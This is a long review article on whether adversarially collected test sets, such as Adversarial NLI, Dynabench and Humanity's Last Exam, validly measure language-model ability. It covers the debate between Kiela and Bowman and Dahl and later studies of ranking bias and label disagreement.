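# Do tests built to fool AI models measure ability? Douwe Kiela, Bowman and Dahl, and the studies that followed

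## How data is collected against a live model, and why Kiela proposed it

Adversarial data collection is a way of building datasets for AI models. People write examples while a live model answers them, and they earn extra when the model gets one wrong and other people confirm the right answer. In 2019, Douwe Kiela, then a researcher at Facebook, and colleagues began using this method to collect language data on a large scale. They proposed it as a better basis for benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), researchers at New York University and Google, soon objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that such test sets obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure.

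### Tests that wore out

Most benchmarks are static. Researchers collect a pool of examples once, train models on one part and test them on another, so the test questions come from the same source as the training data (statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or IID). Every model answers the same questions, so models are easy to compare. Benchmarks used to last for years. Models took about 18 years to reach human accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about six on the ImageNet photographs. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks released in 2018, they reached human level in about a year, according to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). They soon did the same on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement.

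Kiela (2022) put two readings of scores like these on a slide in *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*: "We are done", or "We have a measurement problem". There was plenty of evidence for the second. Models with excellent benchmark scores made mistakes when a tester swapped a few words or added one relevant sentence to a passage. Much of the problem came from annotation artifacts, accidental patterns in a dataset that let a model find the answer without the skill under test. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which Kiela co-wrote, cites an early dataset of questions about pictures. The right answer to 39% of its questions starting with "how many" was "2", so a model could do quite well on those questions without seeing the pictures.

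They studied natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the context), contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from Meta AI's announcement of the dataset (2020), the context is that Socrates is a man and men are mortal. "Socrates is mortal" follows, "Socrates is immortal" is a contradiction, and "Socrates is a philosopher" is neutral. A model that gets only the hypothesis should do little better than the 33% it would score by guessing. But Nie and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model scored about 72% on SNLI, a standard NLI dataset from 2015. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had left clues in them. For instance, writers asked for a contradiction may use more negation, and a model can learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

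### One round of Adversarial NLI

The remedy was to pay people to find such weaknesses. Security researchers had already run contests in which some teams built a system and others tried to break it, and a few language researchers had adopted the format. Nie and colleagues applied it to NLI over three rounds, with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

An item from the second round shows the steps. A worker received a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the target label "contradiction". The worker had to write a hypothesis that contradicted the passage but that the model would label as something else. The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this as following from the passage, so the attempt succeeded, and the worker added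 a short explanation. Other people then checked the hypothesis. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction.

If the model had answered correctly, the writer would have seen the probability the model assigned to each label and tried again, up to five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones. If the verifiers had agreed on a different label, they would have overruled the writer, and the example would have gone into the training set only. The team threw out examples on which nobody agreed.

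At the end of each round, the team divided the collected examples into a test set and a training set. The test set contained only examples that had fooled the model and that verifiers had confirmed, with equal numbers for each label. Some of them came from writers whose work never entered the training data. The training set also included examples the model had answered correctly, which nobody had verified. The team then trained a new model on the old and new data together, and the writers tried to fool it in the next round. The procedure is called *dynamic* adversarial data collection because the model is retrained between rounds.

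The model under attack, called the adversary model, therefore changed between rounds. In round 1 it was BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, trained on SNLI and a similar dataset called MNLI. Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa-Large, a stronger model of the same family, that differed only in their random starting points. The system picked one copy at random for each turn so that writers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 also added passages from news, fiction and speech transcripts to those from Wikipedia. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples.

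Nie and colleagues then trained three models on all their datasets, old and new, and tested each model. The third model, XLNet, had never served as an adversary. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
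| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

Models that scored above 90% on SNLI got about half the items right in round 2 and fewer in round 3. This main result fairly challenged the belief that the task was solved, but part of the drop follows from how the team built the sets. The original model that writers tried to fool in round 1 scored zero on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong. XLNet's scores are better evidence of real difficulty, since nobody had written examples to fool it.

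The gap between models also varies by test set. RoBERTa scores 16 points higher than BERT on the set built against BERT, but less than one point higher on each of the sets built against RoBERTa, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,000 or 1,200 test items. Nie and colleagues took the pattern across their models as a sign that each has its own weaknesses.

The new data still contained some artifacts. RoBERTa trained on hypotheses alone, without the context, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. These scores were well below its 71% on SNLI, but they were above chance and within three points of the full model. To check whether bad training data was the cause of the small gap, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the new data alone. It reached about 86% on MNLI, and they concluded that the test sets were too hard for the models of the day. That may well be right, but reading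 the context still barely improved a model's score on these rounds.

The procedure also gives the share of all the writers' attempts that fooled the live model and survived checking. This share fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, then rose slightly to 8.6% when the more varied texts were added, though on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%. The later models were harder to fool, and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

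### Dynabench

Facebook turned the procedure into a public website, Dynabench, in September 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described the platform and its first four tasks. The first three rounds of the NLI task came from Adversarial NLI. In the question answering task, writers asked questions about a Wikipedia passage, and the model counted as fooled if its answer shared too few words with the writer's. In the sentiment analysis task, many writers took a sentence from a real review and edited it until the model misjudged whether it was positive, negative or neutral. The hate speech task used trained analysts instead of casual workers.

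The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirmed ÷ all examples collected

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues said these rates clearly showed that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing the tasks, since the models and interfaces differed. The 33% error rate for NLI presumably describes only the newer examples. Adversarial NLI's three rounds account for all but about a thousand of the 170,294 examples and had a combined error rate of 9.52%, so a small fourth round could not have raised the total to 33%.

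An error rate of this kind depends on who writes the examples. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowd workers did. A rate of 35% therefore means that these writers succeeded about one time in three when trying hard to fool the model. The rate does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Collecting data this way costs more than the usual method, because many attempts fail and the successful ones need checking. Kiela and colleagues estimated that writing and validating one Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They acknowledged that the cost would probably rise as models improved. They were betting that each example would be worth more, and that the benchmarks might last long enough to justify the extra cost.

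These scores and error rates come from models of 2019 to 2021, so they are evidence about the method but don't show what current models can do. Facebook has since handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that the platform had grown to 24 tasks and 559,229 examples by 2022. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI evaluation, lists the method among the standard patterns of benchmark design.

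### The case for the worst case

Kiela's main argument is that a test should estimate how a model does in the worst case. A static benchmark estimates the average case, which is how often a model is right on examples like those it learned from. Kiela and colleagues call this "much less interesting" than the worst case, because a model has to handle the worst case once people rely on it in a critical system. For example, a hate speech filter that is right on 95% of a random sample can fail much more often in use if people posting abuse look for the kinds of posts it misses.

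In an interview published as Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), Kiela said that banks had been using sentiment models trained on film or restaurant reviews, not on financial text. He thought proper adversarial testing would probably have revealed the problem. A random sample of the banks' own documents would also have revealed it. The example is a good argument for testing a model on the kind of text it will be used on, which is different from testing it on the hardest text anyone can devise.

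Kiela also argued in the interview that static tests measure the wrong kind of generalization. The theory behind them covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples, but people can also understand sentences that nobody has said before. A person can write such sentences on demand and follow up on the model's mistakes. Kiela therefore considered the validated error rate "a much more meaningful signal" than accuracy on a test set that is usually rather arbitrary. Meta AI's launch announcement compared the process to an oral exam, in which a student cannot get by on memorized facts alone.

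The comparison works for the live error rate but much less well for the test sets that a round leaves behind. Once the examples are saved, the next model is given a fixed test again, like a written exam, but an unusual one because it consists of questions that a different model got wrong.

The same distinction matters for the claim that adversarial benchmarks last. Meta AI wrote that the dynamic approach makes the task "impossible to saturate", reasoning that if a model picks up a shortcut, writers will find it and the next round will penalize models that use it. That claim is about the process, and it holds only as long as somebody keeps paying for new rounds. Any single test set can still saturate, as GLUE did. Nie and colleagues wrote that if theirs saturated quickly, it would always be possible to collect another round.

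### Two uses for the same data

The examples a model gets wrong can be used both to test models and to train them. The Dynabench team wanted to do both in what they called a virtuous cycle, in which writers expose a weakness, the next model trains on their examples, and the writers move on to something else. But the two uses need separate arguments. A good test set has to rank models correctly and show how capable they are. Training data has to produce a better model, which it can do even if it would make a very poor test.

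Adversarial NLI already limited its test set to examples that had fooled a model, while its training set also included examples that had not. In the Stanford interview, Kiela said the team wanted the test set to show how far the field still had to go, as "a bit of a reality check". For training, he said, it would be a waste to discard examples that annotators had been paid to write just because they had failed to fool one particular model.

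The first evidence on training with adversarial data was encouraging. Nie and colleagues replaced half of a sample of SNLI and MNLI data with the same amount of adversarial data and retrained RoBERTa. Its accuracy on held-out adversarial examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% for round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3. Its scores on SNLI and MNLI moved by half a point at most, which is the more useful finding, since training on adversarial examples could be expected to help with similar ones. Kiela later said that too much else was going on in that study to settle the question, and that a properly controlled experiment had been needed.

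In 2021 Kiela and colleagues wrote that having a model in the loop was "obviously useful for evaluation", but that it was less clear whether the resulting data was also useful for training in general.

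## The arguments: Bowman and Dahl's objections and the Dynabench team's answers

Bowman and Dahl agreed that the old benchmarks had failed, but they objected to the remedy of putting a model in the loop, which they didn't think was obviously useful for evaluation. They wrote that benchmarking for language understanding "is broken", although Bowman had helped build several of the benchmarks, including SNLI, MNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

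Bowman and Dahl's paper and the Dynabench paper appeared within days of each other in 2021. Bowman and Dahl criticize Dynabench by name, citing its website, but Kiela and colleagues do not cite them. The Dynabench team's answers come from their paper's "Caveats and Objections" section, where they responded to criticisms they expected. Most of Bowman and Dahl's points about test sets appear there in some form.

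### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task from a benchmark. A task is a skill, such as answering questions about a passage. A benchmark tests that skill with particular questions about a particular kind of text. Nobody can prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully, but Bowman and Dahl think a good one should meet four criteria.

The most important criterion is validity. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. At a minimum, the test has to cover the full range of language people use in its domain and plausibly test every skill the task needs. It also has to be free enough of artifacts that a model can't get close to human scores without those skills. Bowman and Dahl reviewed the usual sources of test questions and found that none easily meets these requirements. Ordinary text rarely contains the sentence pairs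 that NLI requires. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, and crowd workers produce a lot of easy, repetitive examples.

The labels must also be reliable. Some errors come from carelessness, but people can also disagree for good reasons. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", for example, though some regulators have argued that it does. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that about 20% of examples across several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous. On such questions, a model can beat any individual person by learning which answer people usually give, which makes "superhuman" scores misleading.

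The next criterion is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two models. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand test examples are typically enough to detect the first improvement, and that the second takes about 100 times as many. The factor of 100 comes from the size of the gap, because a gap ten times smaller takes 10² times the data if nothing else changes. But scores near 98% also vary less by chance than scores near 80%. For two models tested on separate samples, the usual approximation is:

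examples needed ∝ p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The right-hand side is 1,600 for the first comparison and 19,600 for the second, so the increase is about 12-fold rather than 100-fold. Even so, a benchmark that models have nearly solved must be very large to remain useful. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

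Finally, a benchmark should not reward social bias. A model can sometimes raise its score by relying on stereotypes in the test data, for example about which jobs women do. Bowman and Dahl saw no way to make a dataset free of bias, so they proposed adding separate bias tests. SuperGLUE already required such a test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out the result.

### Why hard questions are not enough

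Adversarial test sets have good statistical power. Because the questions are hard, a set of 1,000 can reveal differences between models that an easy set of the same size would miss. Bowman and Dahl object mainly to the validity of these sets. They wrote that collecting examples current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It isn't necessary because careful people can write hard questions without consulting a model, and it isn't sufficient because a question can be hard for reasons that have little to do with the task.

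They treat adversarial data collection as a form of adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the candidate examples that an adversary model gets wrong. One drawback is lost coverage. If the adversary handles negation well, few questions about negation will fool it, so few will enter the test, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose few points for it.

Kiela and colleagues conceded that unnatural data was "a real risk". They recommended testing models on every round and on any good static test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They pointed out that a software developer would not throw away old tests after writing new ones. They also wanted to combine adversarial examples with natural ones, to capture both the worst case and the average case.

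Keeping old rounds protects against a new model forgetting something an earlier one had learned. However, no round tested the skills that the very first adversary already had, and only the static or natural data can cover those. This answer is sensible, but the field still needs the good static tests that Bowman and Dahl were asking for.

The Dynabench team also anticipated the objection that a dataset might depend too heavily on its adversary. Their remedy was an ensemble, a group of models with different designs and random starting points. They doubted that the problem was serious yet, because Adversarial NLI "does not show dramatically different results across models". That claim is hard to reconcile with RoBERTa's results, since its large lead over BERT almost vanished once RoBERTa became the adversary. The ensembles in those rounds were all copies of one model. Dynabench's fourth round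 used two models with different designs, which tests the remedy better.

The Dynabench team conceded that they could not account for models that do not exist yet ("Obviously, we can't") and called the criticism very valid. They hoped that a group of reasonably good current models would be a fair stand-in for future ones, but said they had no guarantee.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how badly a test built from one model's errors can misrank other models. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions represents the task perfectly. Model A misses 100 of them, and those 100 become the test. Model B also misses 100 questions in the pool, including 20 that A missed. Model C misses only 60, but 50 of them are among A's errors. The other 10 are questions that A got right and B missed.

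On the full pool, C is the best of the three, with 94% against 90% for A and B. On the adversarial test, B scores 80% and C scores 50%. The reason is that a model's score depends only on the errors it shares with the adversary:

score = 1 − (errors shared with A ÷ all of A's errors)

B made 80 mistakes on questions that A answered correctly, and the test contains none of those questions. A model can therefore score well either by making fewer errors or by making different ones. Bowman and Dahl worried that researchers would exploit this, for instance by training a new model only on text the adversary had never seen, so that it would make different mistakes. They thought such tactics could slow progress and lead to false claims of discovery.

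A test built from an ensemble of A and B includes every question that either model misses. There are 180 of these, because A and B miss 20 of the same questions. C scores 67%, while A and B each score 44%, so the ranking is right again. But a new model, D, misses 120 of the 1,000 questions, more than any of the others, and only 30 of those 120 are in the test.

| Model | Errors in 1,000 questions | Score on the full pool | Score on A's 100 errors | Score on the 180 errors of A or B |
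|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 80% | 44% |
| C | 60 | 94% | 50% | 67% |
| D | 120 | 88% | not specified | 83% |

D ranks first although it is the worst of the four models. The ensemble corrected the ranking of the models that existed when the test was built, but it couldn't count mistakes that only a later model would make. A larger ensemble would miss fewer of these mistakes. Adding a random sample of the original 1,000 questions would also expose D, but that improvement would come from the random sample rather than the ensemble.

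The numbers show that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. If all models tend to struggle with the same questions, a test built against one of them will rank the others reasonably well. The problem is greatest when the models are of different kinds and have similar overall ability.

### Bowman and Dahl's alternatives

Bowman and Dahl wanted to repair static tests directly. Crowd workers could write the first version of a dataset, and experts could then add examples to fill gaps or counter artifacts. Experts could also intervene while the data was being collected. The makers of OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset, improved their data with small measures such as bonuses for avoiding overused words. Bowman and Dahl suggested either discarding ambiguous questions or asking models to predict how people's answers would divide.

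They also allowed for adversarial *competitions*, in which people attack each of several models and organizers compare how hard it is to find valid examples that each one fails. In the invented case, writers would attack D as well as A, and would find D's 120 errors wherever they were. No model gains from being unlike another, but the comparison is fair only if the attackers are equally skilled and try equally hard against every model. Bowman and Dahl imagined holding such contests occasionally, with an ordinary benchmark for frequent use in between.

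This is close to what Dynabench's validated error rate measures, so the two sides agreed more about live testing than their papers suggest. They disagreed about whether examples collected by attacking one model should be used to test others.

In slides for a 2021 talk on Bowman and Dahl's paper, Bowman wrote that the Dynabench method "does nothing to ensure validity" and can penalize "normal" models, meaning those that resemble the adversary. In the same slides, he called the method a promising way to spot problems in a model's behaviour.

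### What a low score means

Bad rankings are one problem, and another is that people can misread a single low score as a measure of a model's ability. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) discussed this mistake as part of a wider complaint that researchers were describing language models as weaker than they were.

Bowman argued that if a model makes any errors, somebody can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. Models that closely resemble it will also score badly, whatever their ability. The same goes for people. A careful, competent reader who sincerely believes that a burrito is a sandwich would score 0% on a test made up only of questions on which they disagree with the majority. He concluded that absolute scores on these test sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

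He found several papers that had drawn such conclusions anyway. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited the Adversarial NLI results as evidence that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Hidey and colleagues (2020) cited them as evidence that models found numerical reasoning difficult. Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such models, partly from results on data that other researchers had filtered by machine. Bender and colleagues described the filtering as a careful removal of misleading cues, without explaining that it selected examples that models got wrong.

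In a milder case, Kiela and colleagues noted in the Dynabench paper that GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI when it had only a few examples to learn from. They took this as evidence that models were "still far away from human performance on that task". This is fair if "that task" means answering the Adversarial NLI questions, but it doesn't follow for NLI in general, because the test contains only questions that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa.

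"Meaningless" is still a little too strong. A model has a real weakness if it fails questions that were not written to fool it and that people other than the writers can answer. But the score doesn't measure how often that weakness matters on ordinary text.

Bowman thought that underclaiming could do harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Preparing for more capable systems is also harder if the field denies its own progress. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

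### The 2022 workshop and after

Some of Dynabench's defenders thought the objection was easy to meet. Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist and Dynabench co-author, hosted Kiela's Stanford interview in April 2022, where he suggested keeping every example that writers produce, including those the model gets right. This would restore much of the missing coverage, though people trying to fool a model will still write different questions from people who are not. Kiela broadly agreed, but the Adversarial NLI test set had not been built that way.

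That July, researchers held a workshop on the method in Seattle. The proceedings, ACL's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), list Kiela on the advisory committee and three other Dynabench co-authors among the six general chairs. The organizers invited Bowman to give a keynote and, according to the workshop's online programme, put him on a panel with Kiela about the future of data collection.

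In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called the method promising for collecting training data, analysing how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but "unfixably broken" for creating benchmark test sets. He repeated the argument that a test built to target people could bring their score down to 0%, and used his measurements with Jason Phang and others to argue that selecting examples that fool a model also distorts rankings. He added that common data collection interfaces make it easy to count debatable answers against the model by accident.

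Bowman used "unfixably" to describe datasets built *entirely* from examples that a specific system fails, so the word doesn't apply to Potts's suggestion. For those datasets, it seems fair. Better verification can remove wrong labels, and a larger ensemble can reduce the dependence on one model, but neither can add the errors of models that nobody has built.

Bowman proposed collecting data "the hard, slow, boring way" instead. Researchers would decide which kinds of language to study, hire careful workers to write a representative sample and check the results thoroughly. In 2021 he and Dahl worried about the cost of huge datasets. By 2022 he thought smaller test sets were acceptable, partly because pretrained models no longer needed a large training set with every benchmark. He still saw a place for adversarial methods in test design. Researchers could use them to discover which phenomena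 deserve testing, or collect questions that fool unqualified people instead of a model, so that no model's particular mistakes shape the test.

Kiela took the opposite view in his slides for AKBC 2022, a conference on building knowledge bases. He asked why anyone should collect static data in the traditional way at all if the method produces "better training and testing data faster". On cost, he could point to a question answering experiment in which a second model suggested questions to the writers. With this help, 6.08% of questions fooled the target model, against 0.63% with traditional collection, and each question took 43.8 seconds instead of 56.3.

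However, the evidence in Kiela's slides is mostly about training. The slides show that some models became more accurate or harder to fool after training on adversarial data, but not that adversarial test sets rank new models correctly. To evaluate their longest training experiment, he and his colleagues had experts write a test set by hand. The slides also list as an open question how unnatural adversarial data is and how much that matters.

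Bowman sounded more conciliatory in a Stanford podcast interview in February 2023. He recalled "many, many public arguments, especially with Douwe", and said that Dynabench had felt very close to something he would be excited about. He liked the validated error rate and thought the difficulty of tricking a model was a useful measure of its robustness. His remaining objection was to publishing the examples as a conventional benchmark for other models, which he said was an easy way to get misleading results. He described Dynabench's prominent display of test set scores as almost a user interface decision.

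In *Plotting Progress in AI*, Kiela, Thrush and colleagues (2023) listed dynamic benchmarking as one of several approaches researchers had tried, along with static tests and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find harmful behaviour. They wrote that there was "still a lot more work to be done" on evaluating language models properly.

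## Studies of test sets: what selection does to scores, rankings and labels

To measure how often a test built from one model's errors misranks other models, researchers need to build tests against many different models, and paying people to write them all would be expensive. Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, avoided most of this cost in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by using software to select hard questions from existing tests.

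### Filtering four tests with 18 models

The software was AFLite, an algorithm that other researchers had developed to remove easy examples from a dataset. In the version Phang and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Train the adversary model on a small part of the training data (10% for the NLI datasets). Then record the internal numbers it produces for each example, which summarize how the model represents the text.
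2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answers from those numbers alone, each on a different random portion of the training examples.
3. Give the classifiers the test questions, and remove every question that at least 75% of them get right.
4. Remove the most predictable training examples too, train new classifiers on the rest, and repeat until few predictable examples remain.

The filter keeps a question if the classifiers can't easily predict the answer from the adversary model's representation of the text. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half the test questions. Earlier users of AFLite filtered a whole dataset before dividing it into training and test data, but Phang and colleagues never trained the classifiers on test questions, so those questions could not influence the filter.

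They used 18 language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and several versions of the newer DeBERTa. The models ranged from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tests were SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Nobody had used a model to make any of these four tests harder. Each model served as the adversary for each test, which gave 72 filtered tests. All 18 models, trained separately in the normal way, then took all 72.

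### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Filtering lowered all scores, and stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the version filtered with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Scores on the common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

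The order of the models also depended on which adversary had filtered the test. Part of this is noise, since all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, and a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed from one adversary to the next.

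The clearest sign of bias came from testing each model on questions filtered by a model with the same pretrained base. Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their places. Noise alone would not explain this, because it would have raised models in the lower half about as often as it lowered those in the upper half.

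These falls support Bowman and Dahl's worry that a model can gain by differing from the adversary. But the effect on other models was less tidy than in a worked example with four models, and the experiment doesn't show how often such tests generally rank the worse of two models higher.

### The questions people disagree about

SNLI and MNLI include five people's individual judgements of each test question. Their creators kept a question only if at least three people chose the same label. Phang and colleagues used these judgements to check what kind of question survives. The figures below are for MNLI.

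| Adversary | Its score on the full test | Agreement among people on the surviving questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | – | 88.5% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 60.2% | 87.2% |
| BERT-Base | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| BERT-Large | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On the full test, an average of about 4.4 of the five people agreed. The average fell to about 3.7 on the questions left after filtering by the strongest adversary, not far above the minimum of three. Agreement on the questions removed in the first round was near 91% whichever model did the filtering.

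Some of the surviving questions may be hard enough that careless people get them wrong, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which were which. Disagreement can't explain the whole drop in scores, since people still chose the majority label 73% of the time and no model scored above 45%. The surviving questions include some that are hard, but also a far larger share of disputed labels than usual. Phang and colleagues suggested collecting more judgements on such questions and, like Bowman and Dahl, asking models to predict how those judgements would split.

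A varied group of adversaries would not solve the labelling problem, because the trend ran through all the adversaries they tried.

### The check on human-written tests

AFLite only selects questions, whereas Kiela's method has people write them, so Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. On round 1, which people wrote to fool BERT, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

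RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on those two rounds. This was a fresh copy that the writers had not attacked, so it apparently shared the original copies' mistakes. This seriously weakens the idea that several copies of one model make a varied group of adversaries.

They found a milder version of the same pattern on AdversarialQA, a reading test with separate sets of questions written against three different models. Questions written against stronger models were harder for all models. A set seemed to lower the targeted model's score slightly more than other models' scores, but better models still tended to score higher.

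Kiela and colleagues were therefore partly right that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models. Except for the adversary, most models scored about the same on rounds 2 and 3, but this was because they were near chance, where even very different models get similar scores.

The evidence on human-written tests is limited. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for them, and neither was among the strongest. The study also left out large text-generating models such as GPT-3. Phang and colleagues still considered adversarial construction "a viable approach" if the questions cover the task well. They advised testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's score. Their view is much milder than Bowman's "unfixably broken" a year later, and it fits the measurements better. His conclusion rests mainly on the argument about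 coverage.

### AdvScore, an attempted repair

One way to tell a hard question from a bad one is to see whether people can answer it. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, noted that most Dynabench tasks reported no human score. They also warned that adversarial examples might overemphasize rare events or a few weaknesses that their writers happened to notice.

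*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvScore, a measure that includes human answers. AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses everyone's answers to estimate each person's or model's skill and each question's difficulty. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The question's discriminability determines how quickly that chance changes with skill. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has low discriminability, because a skilled person could reasonably say either Atlanta or Tbilisi.

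For each question, AdvScore is:

(chance that skilled people are right − chance that skilled models are right) ÷ (1 + disagreement among experts) × (1 + discriminability)

"Skilled" means above average among people or among models. A question's score is positive if people do better on it than models, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. Sung and colleagues applied this measure to three existing datasets and to AdvQA, a new set of 182 questions. Trivia writers composed AdvQA's questions while watching live models answer, and editors and players then removed poor ones.

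| Dataset | Lead of people over models | Discriminability | Expert disagreement | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (trivia) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (true or false claims) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step questions) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply by 2024. The scores of FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, though AdvQA had an advantage because Sung and colleagues gave prizes to the writers with the highest AdvScores.

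Using ten models makes the measure less dependent on any one of them. It protects against bad questions less than it appears to, because expert disagreement, as defined, can't exceed 0.5 and so can never reduce a question's score by more than a third. The results also depend on which people take part. For example, when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, GPT-4 answered James Cameron, while the person quoted beside it had "no idea".

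A dataset's AdvScore doesn't determine whether it is a good benchmark. Bamboogle had the lowest AdvScore, but its discriminability equals AdvQA's, so it may still be useful for ranking models. A dataset chosen for high AdvScores would leave out most of what models already do well, which brings back the coverage problem.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The worries about bias against particular models and about bad labels also apply to a much newer test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult academic questions, usually called HLE. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final 2,500 questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

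The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how the filter worked in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before submitting a question, an expert had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right. The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

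| Model | Part in the filtering | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Filter | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Filter | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Filter | 4.6% |
| o1 | Filter | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | None | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None, released later | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | None, released later | 25.3% |

The filter models scored above zero because a model can give a different answer when asked again, and because guesses are sometimes right. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is well within the margin of error, so there is no obvious sign that filtering hurt o1 relative to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI made four of the six filter models used for text questions, yet its GPT-5 later outscored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is weak evidence against a large, lasting bias against OpenAI's models. A better check would compare the same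 models on the questions the filter rejected.

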